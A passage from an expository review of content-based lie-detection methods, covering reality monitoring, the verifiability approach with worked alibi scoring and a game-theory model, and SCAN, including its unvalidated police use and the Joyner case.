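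Time information separated true from false accounts best, and it was the only one of the eight criteria for which Gancedo and colleagues expect nearly all further studies to find a difference in the same direction. Results for each of the others varied so much that some studies can be expected to find the reverse. On average, true and false accounts did not differ in the feelings they mentioned, which counts against the idea that accounts of real events contain more emotion. Within sensory information, sounds separated the accounts better than sights. Only one study each had measured smell, taste and bodily sensations, and none of those differences was statistically significant.

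The total score had a d of 0.54, hardly better than time information alone. The four criteria that Vrij and colleagues use (sights, sounds, places and times) had a larger effect than Sporer and Küpper's eight, 0.80 against 0.46. Only two studies had tested the shorter list, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. But some advantage would make sense, because a criterion like affective information counts toward the score without helping to distinguish true accounts from false ones.

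In an earlier review, *The detection of deception with the reality monitoring approach*, Masip, Sporer and colleagues (2005) called the results for individual criteria "not very encouraging", since few of them consistently separated true from false accounts. They also found that the approach as a whole worked above chance and about as well as CBCA. Gancedo and colleagues report a positive average effect for six criteria, but the results behind those averages show the same inconsistency. Another meta-analysis, which pooled reality monitoring with CBCA, reported a much larger effect for the total score.

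Gancedo and colleagues conclude that the method is not ready for court, partly because its error rate is between about 20% and 30%. They define this rate as the share of true accounts that score below the average fabricated one, which understates how often the method is wrong. A cut-off at that average would wrongly reject 29% of true accounts on the overall score, but it would also accept half of the fabricated ones. With the cut-off halfway between the two averages and equal numbers of true and fabricated accounts, a d of 0.54 means that about 39% of all judgements are wrong.

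Their other objection is that the criteria measure signs of having perceived an event, which need not have happened to the witness. In many experiments, the "true" account described a video that the participant had watched. The external criteria, meaning all the signs of perception taken together, worked better for those accounts (d = 0.54) than for accounts of events that the participants had lived through (d = 0.34). A court needs to know whether something happened to the witness, but a woman who watched a thief take another customer's bag has a genuine perceptual memory of a theft and could draw on it to claim that the bag was hers.

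The external criteria had an average effect of 1.21 for children aged 3 to 8, after a correction for unreliable coding, compared with 0.42 for older children and 0.51 for adults. But results for the youngest group ranged from strongly negative to very large and positive, so the average is a poor guide to any particular child. Coders who counted details found larger differences than coders who gave each account an overall rating. Nearly all the studies took place in laboratories, and some used accounts as short as 62 words, which give coders little detail to score.

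### The trouble with cognitive operations

Cognitive operations are the only criterion on the list whose presence is supposed to indicate a lie. Without this criterion, an examiner can only point out that signs of truth are missing, which does not establish that the statement is a lie.

Researchers have never agreed on what the term covers. Schooler and colleagues counted both the thoughts people reported having while they looked at the slide and those they had later, when they read the questions. Alonso-Quecuty used a broader category, "idiosyncratic information", and Gancedo and colleagues had to combine the two categories under one heading. In the café example, "I moved the bag because I didn't trust him" reports a thought the speaker had during the event. "It must have been after three, because the school kids were in" is reasoning done while giving the statement, and people with real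 memories also reason this way when they try to work out a time.

CBCA treats some of the same material as evidence of truth. When the boy in the bicycle shop says "I thought, good, a customer", a CBCA rater gives him credit for describing his own mental state. A reality monitoring coder who defines cognitive operations broadly would count the same words against him.

The average effect for signs of thinking, −0.11, is in the predicted direction but close to zero. Gancedo and colleagues estimate that the effect in an individual setting could be anywhere from −0.93, which would strongly support the theory, to 0.70, which would be strong evidence against it. Signs of thinking were more common in fabricated accounts among adults but in true accounts among children. The direction also depended on the scoring method, with coders who counted such statements finding more in fabricated accounts and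 coders who used rating scales finding more in true ones. Gancedo and colleagues advise leaving the criterion out of the total, and the evidence gives no reason to treat it as a sign of lying.

### Delay, rehearsal and borrowed experience

Most witnesses have told their story several times, to friends, the police and perhaps a lawyer, before anyone assesses it. Each telling may make the memory more like a finished story. Researchers can test this with Hippocorpus, a large collection of stories. Sap, Horvitz and colleagues (2020) built it for *Recollection versus Imagination* by paying writers on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

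Writers produced 2,779 stories of 15 to 25 sentences about something memorable that had happened to them in the past six months, each with a short summary. Other writers received one of these summaries at random and imagined a story on the same topic, producing 2,756 stories. Two or three months later, some of the original writers retold their stories using their own summaries as prompts, which added another 1,319.

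Sap and colleagues then measured how far each sentence followed from the ones before it. They used a language model to calculate the probability of every sentence twice, once given only the summary and once given the summary and all earlier sentences. For a sentence s with |s| tokens, the measure is

linearity = [log p(s | summary, earlier sentences) − log p(s | summary)] / |s|

A high value means that the earlier sentences made the current one much easier to predict. After "I went to the counter", the value would be high for "I ordered a coffee" and lower for a remark about a stranger's umbrella.

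Imagined stories were more linear (d = 0.52), which fits the CBCA criterion of unstructured production. Other differences were smaller. Recalled stories contained slightly more specific events and more concrete words (d = 0.13). Imagined stories contained more words about thinking, such as "because" and "know" (d = 0.30), as Johnson and Raye would expect. They also contained more emotional words, which doesn't fit the idea that memories of real events contain more feeling.

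True stories became more like imagined ones when they were retold. They became more linear (d = 0.17, about a third of the gap between recalled and imagined stories), mentioned fewer specific events and used more words about thinking. Stories about events that the writers often thought or talked about were also more linear and less concrete. Stories about older events included more general knowledge about how such things usually go, but Sap and colleagues found no other reliable link with the event's age. Rehearsal therefore seems to matter more than delay, at least within the few months they studied.

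The design leaves some doubt about the size of these effects. The writers of imagined and retold stories worked from a summary, while the first group wrote without one. A summary may encourage a tidier story. The language model was trained on fiction, which could make invented stories look more predictable, although the result held with models trained on other text. Nobody checked that the recalled events had happened. The people who imagined stories had no reason to deceive anyone, so Hippocorpus is evidence about imagination and only indirectly about lying.

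A liar can also make a false account resemble a true one by borrowing from real events. Even honest people confuse imagined and real events more easily when the imagined event is related to something real. In *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin found that people were more likely to claim they had seen an imagined object if it resembled something they had seen, and that errors increased with the number of such objects. Real experience through a different sense can also cause confusion. In *Cross-modal confusions between perceived and imagined events*, Henkel, Franklin and Johnson (2000) found that people most often believed they had seen an event when they had imagined seeing it and had actually heard it.

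These experiments tested honest mistakes, but a liar can do the same thing on purpose, as some of Loconte and Kleinberg's participants did. If the woman in the café really had a bag stolen two years ago, she can say it happened last Tuesday and keep the dripping umbrella, the noise of the school kids and her annoyance about the coat. Only the date would be false, and an investigator might be able to check it.

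## The verifiability approach and the liar's choice of which details to give

In the verifiability approach (VA), an analyst counts the details in a statement that an investigator could check, on the theory that liars avoid giving such details for fear that someone will check them. The psychologists Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher developed the method and published their first experiments on it in 2014.

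### The liar's dilemma

Suppose a man stole a laptop from an office on Tuesday, and a detective asks him where he was between six and seven that evening. "I was out" will not convince her, because people tend to believe accounts more readily when they seem more detailed. If he says he was at the launderette and a neighbour was using the next machine, she can ask the neighbour, and the launderette may have a camera. So he says he was at home alone, lying on the sofa and listening to the fridge, which fills out the story but gives her nothing to check. Vrij and colleagues describe this as a way for liars to sound sincere and avoid exposure.

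The argument depends much less on memory than reality monitoring does. The thief may remember Tuesday perfectly and be good at making things up, but he leaves the neighbour out because he is afraid of what she would say. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* adds that liars pad their accounts with sensory details that nobody can check, which makes the accounts look more truthful to a reality monitoring analyst. If so, an analyst should do better by ignoring these details.

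Honest speakers can give only the checkable details they remember, so memory still matters. A liar who thinks nobody will check has little reason to avoid giving such details.

### Scoring an alibi

The coder first marks every detail about what the speaker did or perceived, where things were and when they happened. Feelings and background remarks do not count. The coder then decides which of these details an investigator could check. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, treated a detail as verifiable if it concerned an activity that met at least one of these conditions:

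- the speaker did it with a person whom an investigator could identify
- such a person witnessed it
- it left a record, such as a card payment, or the speaker believed a security camera might have captured it

In the verifiability approach, a person mentioned in a statement can count as a verifiable detail without being named. Verschuere and colleagues counted a cafeteria worker because the place and time of the meal would be enough to find that person. The coder does not check the details, so the method differs from comparing claims with records, which people can do with a language model's output.

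Here is an alibi for the Tuesday evening, made up for illustration:

> I got to the launderette on Mill Road at ten past six and paid by card. Dina from the flat below was folding sheets at the next machine. Then I went outside and smoked. It smelled of wet dog. I was fed up with the whole day.

| Words | Details | Verifiable | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got to the launderette, at ten past six, paid by card | 3 | 3 | The card payment left a record |
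| Dina folding sheets, at the next machine | 2 | 2 | An investigator can find Dina |
| Then, went outside, smoked | 3 | 0 | No witness or record |
| Smelled of wet dog | 1 | 0 | No witness or record |
| Fed up with the whole day | 0 | 0 | A feeling |

The count is 5. The ratio, in the form most studies now use, is

verifiable details / all details = 5 / 9 = 0.56

Some early studies divided by the unverifiable details instead, which gives 5 / 4 = 1.25. Now compare the thief's version:

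> I was at home on my own from six. I lay on the sofa and listened to the fridge humming. Then I made toast in the kitchen and burnt it.

This account also has nine details (at home, from six, lay down, on the sofa, the humming, then, made toast, in the kitchen, burnt it). None of them is verifiable, so both scores are 0. An analyst who counted all details could not tell the two accounts apart.

The ratio is meant to allow for talkativeness, because it compares the verifiable details with the rest of the same person's statement.

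### The information protocol and its replication

In the first experiment, reported in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) asked only 38 people to write truthfully or falsely about what they had done in a recent half-hour. Liars gave fewer verifiable details than truth tellers and about as many unverifiable ones. The count of verifiable details classified 79% of participants correctly, compared with 71% for the ratio and 63% for the count of all details.

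In a second experiment, *The verifiability approach* by Nahari, Vrij and Fisher tested what happens when people know how the method works. The 44 liars had stolen an exam on a university campus, while the 43 truth tellers had gone about their normal business there. The experimenters then told half the participants that someone would look at whether their details could be checked, an instruction researchers call the information protocol. Everyone then wrote a statement claiming to have done nothing unusual.

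The protocol should affect the two groups differently. An honest person might not think a card payment worth mentioning, and can add it at no risk after hearing the instruction. A liar has to ignore the instruction or supply details that could expose the lie. Nahari and colleagues found that the instruction led truth tellers, but not liars, to give more verifiable details, which made the lies easier to detect. Among informed participants, truth tellers averaged 17.9 verifiable details and liars 7.0, a d of 1.14, or about 72% correct by the formula given earlier. Learning the CBCA criteria, by contrast, helps liars.

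Verschuere and colleagues repeated the informed half of this experiment in the Netherlands with 38 truth tellers and 34 liars. They preregistered the study, filing their predictions, coding rules and analysis plan before collecting any data. In the table, a positive d means truth tellers scored higher.

| Measure | Truth tellers | Liars | d | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable details | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.50 | Higher for truth tellers: confirmed |
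| Unverifiable details | 17.6 | 13.8 | 0.38 | Higher for liars: not confirmed |
| Verifiable / unverifiable | 1.72 | 0.50 | 0.24 | Higher for truth tellers: not confirmed |
| All details | 24.8 | 17.6 | 0.80 | None, included for comparison |

The main prediction held, and Verschuere and colleagues count the replication as a success. But the effect was less than half the original size, enough to classify only about 60% of statements correctly. One truthful statement with a ratio of 43 also inflated the difference in average ratios. Without it, the truth tellers' average would have been about 0.60, close to the liars' 0.50.

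Differences in procedure may explain part of the drop. Truth tellers had 15 minutes on campus instead of 30, because the theft took less time there, and so had less opportunity to do anything checkable. Only 46% of participants thought it likely that the interviewer would check their details. Among those 33 people the effect was somewhat larger (d = 0.64), but the group is too small to show that expecting a check increased it. Since everyone received the protocol, the replication did not test whether the protocol helps.

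A bigger problem for the theory is that counting every detail separated the groups better than counting only the verifiable ones. Verschuere and colleagues found the same pattern in the original data, with a d of 1.56 for all details and 1.14 for verifiable ones. Only the first, 38-person experiment showed the opposite. If the total works at least as well, coders could skip the second step. Fear of exposure also does not easily explain why liars in the replication gave fewer details that nobody could check. Perhaps they had less to say, or thought it safer to say less about everything.

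### Two meta-analyses

Two teams published meta-analyses in 2021. Palena, Caso and colleagues (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, found that truth tellers gave more verifiable details (g = 0.42, from 20 comparisons) and a higher ratio of verifiable to total details (g = 0.49, from 18). Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer (2021), in *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach*, found a d of 0.49 for both measures, from 28 and 26 comparisons respectively. Neither team found reliable evidence that liars give more unverifiable details.

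These effects correspond to about 58% to 60% correct judgements, roughly the same as for the total reality monitoring score. The second analysis's range of uncertainty, from 0.25 to 0.74, corresponds to 55% to 64%. The two analyses do not independently confirm each other, because the literature was small and they must have included many of the same experiments. Vrij and Nahari also co-wrote the first analysis. Verschuere and colleagues cite a review in which all 13 published reports on VA had at least one of the method's three inventors as an author.

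Palena and colleagues found that the count worked better when interviewers used the information protocol, and that its effect also depended on whether the statement concerned a particular event. The effect for the ratio depended on the medium in which people gave their statements. In the second analysis, verifiable details separated the groups much better when the statement was a suspect's alibi, but less well when participants had an incentive to appear credible. The alibi finding is encouraging for police work, but the incentive finding is not, since a real suspect has far more to gain from being believed than a student who hopes to enter a prize draw.

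### When a liar would choose to stay vague

Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2022), in *Lie Detection*, used game theory to find when the liar's dilemma should make statements informative. In their model a suspect, who knows whether he is guilty, gives a judge either a precise statement or a vague one. Innocent suspects are always precise. A guilty suspect can be precise too, but making up the details takes mental effort, written λ. After a precise statement the judge can convict, acquit, or pay to check the statement first. The check is correct with probability r, which is above one half.

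The suspect's payoff is 1 if the judge acquits him and 0 if she convicts him. If she convicts him after a check shows that he lied, he also suffers a penalty π. Only guilty suspects are vague, so she convicts everyone who is vague, and a guilty suspect's payoff from being vague is 0.

If the judge checked every precise statement, a liar would escape with probability 1 − r and be caught with probability r. His expected payoff from a precise lie would be

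(1 − r) − rπ − λ

This is below 0, so that he would do better to stay vague, when

λ > 1 − r(1 + π)

If checks are right 80% of the time and there is no extra penalty, the right-hand side is 0.2, so the mental effort of inventing the details must outweigh a fifth of what an acquittal is worth to the liar. If checks are right only 60% of the time, it must outweigh two-fifths. With 80% reliability and an extra penalty of 0.25, the right-hand side falls to 0, and any mental effort is enough.

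When this condition holds, guilty suspects still lie precisely some of the time, provided that checking is cheap enough to be worthwhile and the judge does not already lean strongly towards innocence. Suppose she regards wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals as equally bad. Writing b for her initial probability that the suspect is innocent and c for the cost of a check, the share of guilty suspects who give a precise statement is

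p = [b / (1 − b)] × (1 − r + c) / (r − c)

With b = 0.5, c = 0.1 and r = 0.8, p is 0.43. Hearing a precise statement then raises the judge's probability of innocence from 50% to 70%, before she has checked anything. If r rises to 0.9, p falls to 0.25 and a precise statement raises the probability of innocence to 80%.

Neither the penalty nor the mental effort of lying appears in this formula. Once the condition holds, a harsher penalty lets the judge check less often, but guilty suspects lie as often as before. Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that more reliable checks help more than harsher punishment or interviews that make lying harder.

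The model also includes cases in which liars copy honest suspects. A judge who is nearly sure of a suspect's innocence will acquit without checking, so a guilty suspect can safely be precise. If lying is easy, checks are unreliable, and the judge has no strong view either way, guilty suspects are always precise and she learns something only by checking. If checks are too burdensome to be worth making at all, some guilty suspects still stay vague, but the judge does no better on average than she would by ruling on the earlier evidence alone.

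The laboratory results are hard to interpret because participants have good reason to doubt that anyone will obtain camera footage or trace a witness. The mental effort of inventing details, rather than fear of a check, may therefore account for much of the difference that researchers observe. People who lie to the police may find inventing details easier, because they have had weeks to prepare or have a lawyer's help. They may also worry more about a check, which would make the method more effective.

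### Honest people with nothing to check

The model assumes that every innocent suspect can give a precise statement, but many innocent people were at home alone when the crime happened. Ioannidis and colleagues class "I was home alone sleeping in my bed" as vague, however clear it is, because a judge would find it hard to verify. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* contrasts a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen during a burglary with one who says she was on the number 25 bus. Both may be telling the truth, but only the second has given investigators much to check. The information protocol may even make things worse for the woman in the kitchen, because she is asked for evidence she does not have.

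In *Verifiable information in truthful statements*, 193 participants truthfully described what they had done between two and six o'clock the previous afternoon. They gave an average of 42 verifiable and 34 unverifiable details in the first study, and 43 and 35 in the second, so about 55% of the details were verifiable. Among the truth tellers in the Dutch replication, who described 15 minutes on a campus, the share was about 29%. A cut-off that suited the first group would label many honest members of the second as liars, and would probably mislabel even more honest people if they were asked about three in the morning.

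Some real experiences, such as pain and nightmares, leave few traces and usually have no witnesses. Verschuere and colleagues cite a study of invented post-traumatic stress disorder that found no difference between liars and truth tellers (d = −0.03).

Plans pose a related difficulty because a future event has not yet left any records. In *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, people described their weekend plans, and the liars mentioned more people and places than the truth tellers, a pattern that appeared again in a second sample. A named person or place is not always a verifiable detail in the VA sense, but the result is a reason for caution about software that counts names as a substitute. The result is fairly easy to reconcile with the theory, because a liar who names a friend and a restaurant for Saturday can later say that the plan fell through.

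### True details in a false account

A liar can also give checkable details that are true. The insurance claimant who invents only the theft of her bag can truthfully mention the card machine, the staff and the café's camera. All of these would raise her score, although none shows that anyone took the bag.

Vernham, Vrij and colleagues (2020), in *Applying the Verifiability Approach to Deception Detection in Alibi Witness Situations*, studied this problem with pairs of friends. Thirty truth-telling pairs walked round a park together and answered questions about it, such as how many slides the playground had. In 29 lying pairs, one friend did this alone while the other stole £20 from an office. Every pair then had to convince an investigator that they had been in the park together. In the lying pairs, the friend who had gone to the park could give many true, checkable details about the visit,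 and lied only about the other friend being there.

Vernham and colleagues therefore separated details that showed a pair were together from details that showed only where one member had been. Truth-telling pairs gave more details of the first kind than lying pairs did, and writing a joint statement increased the number only for truth-tellers. One friend's word that the other was there counted as verifiable only if a third source, such as another person or a camera, could back it up. That rule seems sensible, since Vernham and colleagues cite surveys in which 61% of people thought they could find someone to support a false alibi and 82% said they would lie for a romantic partner.

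The same approach would help with the café claim if the analyst knew to count only details that bear on the theft.

A lie that moves a true event to another day is harder to deal with. Suppose the laptop thief went to the launderette on Monday, when Dina was folding sheets, and says it was Tuesday. His statement scores 5 out of 9, the same as an honest one would, and every detail bears on the alibi. A check of the card record might still expose him, because the record has a date. But if he paid in cash, the detective has only Dina, who may remember seeing him but not which evening it was. In the model, he is harder to deter because using Monday's details means the lie takes less effort to construct and the check is less reliable.

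Researchers have tested the method mostly on students and staged events. Palena and colleagues call for field studies, but practitioners already have advice on using the method. *A short guide to aid in deception detection*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, covers how to draw out verifiable details and use their number to help judge whether an account is true. An interviewer with the power to investigate can also check the names, places and times that the protocol draws out. Calling the card company about Tuesday evening would provide much stronger evidence than a score of 5 out of 9.

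## Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) and its use by police without validation

Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) is a commercial technique that police officers use to look for signs of deception in written statements. Avinoam Sapir, a former polygraph examiner with the Israeli police, based it on his experience with the people he had tested. He began teaching it in the United States in the mid-1980s through his company, the Laboratory for Scientific Interrogation (LSI). In *Detecting Lies and Deceit* (2008), Aldert Vrij reports that he asked an international audience of criminal investigators in 2006 which lie detection tool they mainly used, and the most common answer was SCAN. He had not planned to cover SCAN in the book, because so little research on it existed.

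### How an analyst reads a statement

The investigator asks a suspect, witness or alleged victim to write down everything that happened during a certain period. The person writes by hand, with no investigator in the room, and must not cross anything out. The analyst then marks up a copy, circling pronouns and colouring other features. Sapir prefers analysts to know nothing about the case. From the marked copy, the analyst draws up interview questions, decides whether the writer is lying, or both.

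Suppose money has disappeared from a shop, and an assistant writes this made-up statement:

> I counted the till with my manager, Carol. Locked up at six. Later on I went back for my phone. The money was in the safe when I left.

A SCAN analyst would notice that "Locked up" lacks an "I", that "Later on" skips some time, and that the assistant never writes "I did not take the money". The analyst would then ask who locked up, what the assistant did after six, and whether she took the money.

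SCAN has no fixed list of criteria, but researchers usually test the 12 in the table. The last two columns show the percentages of true and fabricated statements in which raters found each criterion. These figures come from an experiment in *Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) Cannot Distinguish Between Truthful and Fabricated Accounts* (Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues, 2016).

| Feature | What the analyst looks for | Supposed sign of | True | Fabricated |
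|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of allegations | "I did not do it" | Truth | – | – |
| Social introduction | People introduced clearly, such as "my wife Lisa" | Truth | 77 | 87 |
| Structure | About 20% before the event, 50% on it, 30% after | Truth | 68 | 56 |
| Emotions | Feelings, especially after the climax of the story | Truth | 84 | 76 |
| Objective and subjective time | More words for longer periods | Truth | 62 | 69 |
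| First person, past tense | "I saw the smoke" | Truth | 92 | 94 |
| Pronouns | "I" and "my" where a reader expects them | Truth | 97 | 97 |
| Change in language | A "car" that becomes a "vehicle" for no clear reason | Lying | 12 | 25 |
| Spontaneous corrections | Crossings-out | Lying | 56 | 58 |
| Lack of conviction or memory | "I think", "I can't remember" | Lying | 19 | 16 |
| Out of sequence or extraneous | Broken time order, irrelevant facts | Lying | 21 | 22 |
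| Missing information | "Later on", "finally" | Lying | 75 | 68 |

The criteria can seem convincing in single cases. Vrij repeats the case of a man who reported his car stolen and wrote, "Went shopping for half an hour. Came out it was gone". The missing "I" and "my" supposedly showed that he was distancing himself from the story, and he later confessed that nobody had stolen the car. But the example doesn't show how many honest people write in the same clipped way.

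### Features that count as truth in CBCA

CBCA counts corrections, gaps in memory, broken time order and irrelevant details as signs of truthfulness, while SCAN counts them as signs of deception. The boy in the bicycle shop got 5 of his 23 CBCA points for such features. If he had given his account in writing, a SCAN analyst would have counted the lady with the tandem, the late mention of the closing door and "I don't know if it was one hand or two" against him.

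Vrij thinks CBCA assumes a liar who wants to convince someone that an invented event happened, while SCAN assumes one who is hiding a real event and makes little effort to replace it with a story. In a later chapter, *Deception Detection* (2015), Vrij points out that at least four SCAN criteria concern what the writer leaves out. Lee and Jo (2010) write in *Empirical Validation of SCAN* that the technique also assumes at least 90% of a liar's statement is true, so the analyst looks for where a mostly true account omits something.

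Many lies work like that, including the embedded lies in Loconte and Kleinberg's experiment. But Sapir gives no theoretical reason why liars should produce these particular features. Memory-based methods are at least based on how people remember events, and honest people do forget things and correct themselves.

Vrij found that many CBCA studies showed no difference between truth tellers and liars on the four shared features. When studies did find a difference, the features were more common in true statements. In the table above, corrections and memory gaps are about equally common in true and false statements, which doesn't support treating them as signs of either truth or deception.

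### Two studies of police statements

Early evidence seemed to support SCAN. In 1994 Lawrence Driscoll published an analysis of 30 statements that suspects had written just before taking a polygraph test. SCAN correctly classified 8 of the 11 apparently truthful statements and 18 of the 19 doubtful ones. The best single criterion was whether the suspect denied the allegation.

The weakness of Driscoll's study is that nobody knew for certain which suspects had lied. Lee and Jo explain that Driscoll sorted the statements by evidence such as confessions and polygraph results, so the study partly measured whether SCAN agreed with the polygraph, which is itself disputed. Driscoll warned against acting on the written analysis alone, and Vrij considers the study's accuracy figures untrustworthy.

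Smith (2001), in *Reading Between the Lines*, evaluated SCAN for the British Home Office, which wanted to know whether UK police should use it. Five groups of assessors judged 27 statements. Three groups had SCAN training and varying experience with it, the fourth was made up of experienced detectives without the training, and the fifth of new recruits. The SCAN groups correctly classified at least 80% of the truthful statements and 75% of the deceptive ones, but the experienced detectives did about as well without SCAN.

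Lee and Jo describe the same results more favourably, as 80.2% correct for assessors with SCAN training and 58.0% for those without. The second figure combines detectives with recruits, so part of the gap may come from experience in police work. Armistead (2011), in *Detecting deception in written statements*, reanalysed the data, found faults in the design and the statistics, and argued that the results justified more research on SCAN. Armistead also disputed the conclusion that SCAN users were no better than experienced detectives. Vrij replies that this dispute hardly matters because nobody knows which statements were true. Police had classified the statements using confessions and supporting evidence, and a SCAN reading may have influenced how they sought both.

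### Experiments in which researchers knew the truth

Nahari, Vrij and Fisher avoided that problem in *Does the truth come out in the writing?* (2012), with 61 participants. Some lied about everything they had just done, some had committed a mock theft and lied only about that, and the rest told the truth. Coders scored each statement for SCAN and for reality monitoring. Snook (2013), a psychologist writing in a Canadian police magazine, reports that SCAN classified between 50% and 60% of statements correctly. Reality monitoring was about 71% accurate in distinguishing truth tellers from people who lied about everything.

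The participants who lied only about the theft are the most relevant, because SCAN is supposed to find what a writer has concealed in a mostly true account. Reality monitoring distinguished them from truth tellers, but SCAN did not. The groups were small, however, and Snook notes that coders reached 80% agreement on only about half of the criteria.

Bogaard and colleagues had a larger sample and more consistent scoring. They asked 117 students in Maastricht to write roughly a page about a recent bad experience and another about one they had invented. One rater had completed the three-day SCAN course and trained three others for two hours. Agreement between the raters was high, with an average kappa of about 0.77. Nobody had accused the students of anything, so the raters could not score denials and used the remaining 11 criteria.

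The average SCAN total was 5.33 for true statements and 5.15 for fabricated ones. Bogaard and colleagues calculated an effect of d = 0.12, which corresponds to about 52% correct judgements. They also used a statistical procedure to find the best weight for each criterion. The weighted criteria correctly classified 59% of the true statements and 65% of the fabricated ones, but these figures fell to 53% and 50% in cross-validation, which tests the weights on statements that were not used to set them. CBCA and reality monitoring totals did distinguish true from fabricated statements for some of the same material, so the statements themselves probably don't explain SCAN's poor results.

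Only changes in language reliably distinguished the two kinds of statement, appearing in 29 fabricated statements and 14 true ones. Classifying every statement with such a change as fabricated, and the rest as true, would have been correct for about 56% of the statements. SCAN analysts are supposed to ignore changes that the story justifies, but Sapir's manual does not explain what counts as a justification, so the raters scored every change.

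Of the experiments, Lee and Jo's produced the most favourable result for SCAN. Thirty students in South Korea watched a one-minute video of a car theft and described it truthfully, 30 watched it and described it falsely, and 30 watched a nature film and pretended to have seen a theft. On a scale where more points meant more signs of lying, truth tellers averaged 3.03 and the two groups of liars 4.17 and 4.10. These differences correspond to d values of about 0.9 and 0.8, or roughly two thirds of statements classified correctly, which is better than the average for reality monitoring or the verifiability approach.

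The results for individual criteria were less encouraging. Changes in language were more common among truth tellers (83%) than among the students who invented a theft (60%), the reverse of the Maastricht result. Raters found improper use of pronouns in 73% of the true statements, and Lee and Jo note that Korean schoolchildren learn to leave out repeated pronouns for style. Irrelevant information was more common in the invented accounts (43%) than in the true ones (7%), as Sapir predicts. The invented accounts often included what the writer had been doing before the theft, such as going home because there was no money for a gaming café. Truth tellers had only a silent one-minute video to describe, so they had less reason to include such background. Lee and Jo thought a difference of about one point was too small to justify using SCAN as a lie detector on real witnesses.

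Police officers who trust SCAN object that inventing a story in a laboratory is different from lying about a crime. Bogaard and colleagues reply that Sapir doesn't restrict his criteria to lies about crimes, so any difference between true and false statements should also appear in an experiment. Their reply is fair, given how Sapir teaches the technique. Suspects with much to lose may still write differently from students, but the two studies of police statements cannot show whether they do.

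### Disagreement between analysts

SCAN users in Smith's study differed in the criteria they relied on when explaining their verdicts. *SCAN as an investigative tool* (Vanderhallen, Jaspaert and Vervaeke, 2016) reports that police officers with SCAN training classified 68% of statements about traffic accidents correctly, compared with 72% for officers who did not use SCAN and 65% for students. Each person judged only four statements, so small differences are weak evidence, but the training brought no visible benefit. In a second study, raters often disagreed about which criteria a statement contained.

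For *SCAN is largely driven by 12 criteria* (2014), Bogaard and four colleagues collected 82 sexual abuse cases in which the Dutch police had used SCAN. Two coders independently examined the statements of victims, suspects and witnesses, and the follow-up steps SCAN analysts had recommended. Twelve criteria accounted for most of the analyses, but in these real cases, too, the coders agreed poorly on most of the 12.

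The later Maastricht experiment shows that scorers can agree well when they have a fixed list, a scoring scale and the same training. Accuracy still stayed at chance, so inconsistent scoring cannot be the only reason that SCAN fails.

### Police use and the Joyner case

The American news organisation ProPublica investigated the use of SCAN in 2019. At the time, LSI's website listed 417 US agencies that had received training. ProPublica obtained records of purchases by 40 state and local agencies, mostly from the previous ten years. The Texas Rangers sent 26 people on a course in December 2017 and another 17 in July 2019. The US State Department spent $132,500 on training in 2014.

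In 2016 an interrogation research group run by the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Defense concluded that SCAN was widely used despite a lack of supporting research, and named the FBI, the CIA and Army intelligence among the users. The FBI still bought more SCAN training in 2018. LSI advertised a validity above 95%, citing a survey by an unnamed government agency. Glynis Bogaard, who attended a course in Belgium in 2010, told ProPublica that Sapir claimed to have data but said he would not publish it.

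Courts have rarely examined the technique, because police mostly use it early in an investigation. In 1992 Sandra Hernandez disappeared in Elkhart, Indiana, and detectives gave a nine-page questionnaire to two suspects, including her co-worker Ricky Joyner. A detective trained in SCAN judged the other man truthful and Joyner deceptive. Joyner had written "went home" without "I", and "a girlfriend" where the detective expected "my girlfriend". His handwriting grew larger near the end of one answer. Asked why the police should believe him, he wrote that he had nothing to hide. The detective objected that this was not the same as saying he had not lied.

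Joyner's answers were full of spelling mistakes and missing words, so a dropped "I" could easily reflect how he wrote. He had also answered "No" when the form asked whether he had caused Hernandez's disappearance, which a SCAN analyst might have counted in his favour. Police later found her dead, and a jury convicted Joyner of murder on other evidence, some of which ProPublica has questioned. The conviction cannot confirm the SCAN reading, because that reading helped direct the investigation.

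### SCAN as a guide to further questions

Some supporters say that SCAN should only guide the next interview. Smith thought it might be useful early in an investigation, and Vrij likes the idea of using it to choose questions. Lee and Jo suggest that if a statement changes what it calls a thief, first to "the driver" and then to "that person", the interviewer can ask for a fuller description. A liar may struggle to give one, or may be unsettled that the interviewer noticed the change. LSI told ProPublica that physical evidence or a freely given confession had settled each case its students solved.

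Using SCAN to guide an interview is less risky than using it to reach a verdict, since an honest writer can explain a gap. But the guide is useful only if it leads the interviewer to the right passages. In the Maastricht experiment, raters found missing information in three quarters of the true statements and in slightly fewer of the fabricated ones, so an interviewer following these marks would have questioned honest writers at least as often as liars. The experiments measured scores and verdicts, not whether SCAN produces better questions than a careful detective would ask without it.

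In practice, users do judge whether people are lying. The Elkhart detective did so in a typed report, and a New Jersey police department advertised the course in 2017 as a way to "know immediately when someone is being deceptive". Vrij warns that officers who conclude that a suspect is lying may use interrogation methods meant to break down the suspect's resistance, which can make innocent people confess. A false confession would then look like proof that SCAN had worked.

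An interviewer can follow up a vague statement without using SCAN. Joyner wrote that he had spent the night with a girlfriend, and a detective could ask for her name and speak to her without interpreting the word "a".

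## Accuracy in controlled experiments

CBCA and reality monitoring have a much longer experimental record than SCAN. Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements*, pooled 56 studies of the two methods and left out SCAN because they found only five studies of it. Six of the 56 used statements from real cases, and the rest were laboratory experiments.

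### The standard experiment

An experimenter needs ground truth, which means knowing independently whether each statement is true. The surest way is to decide in advance who will lie. For example, thirty students might help a stranger mend a puncture while another thirty only read a description of the repair. An interviewer then asks all sixty what they did, and raters score the transcripts. If students are assigned to the groups at random, talkative students should be about equally common in both, so a difference in average scores probably reflects the difference between remembering and inventing.

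In an easier design, participants describe either a real event from their past or one they make up. The researcher has to trust them about whether the event is real unless someone else can confirm it. Santtila and colleagues asked the parents of the children in their study.

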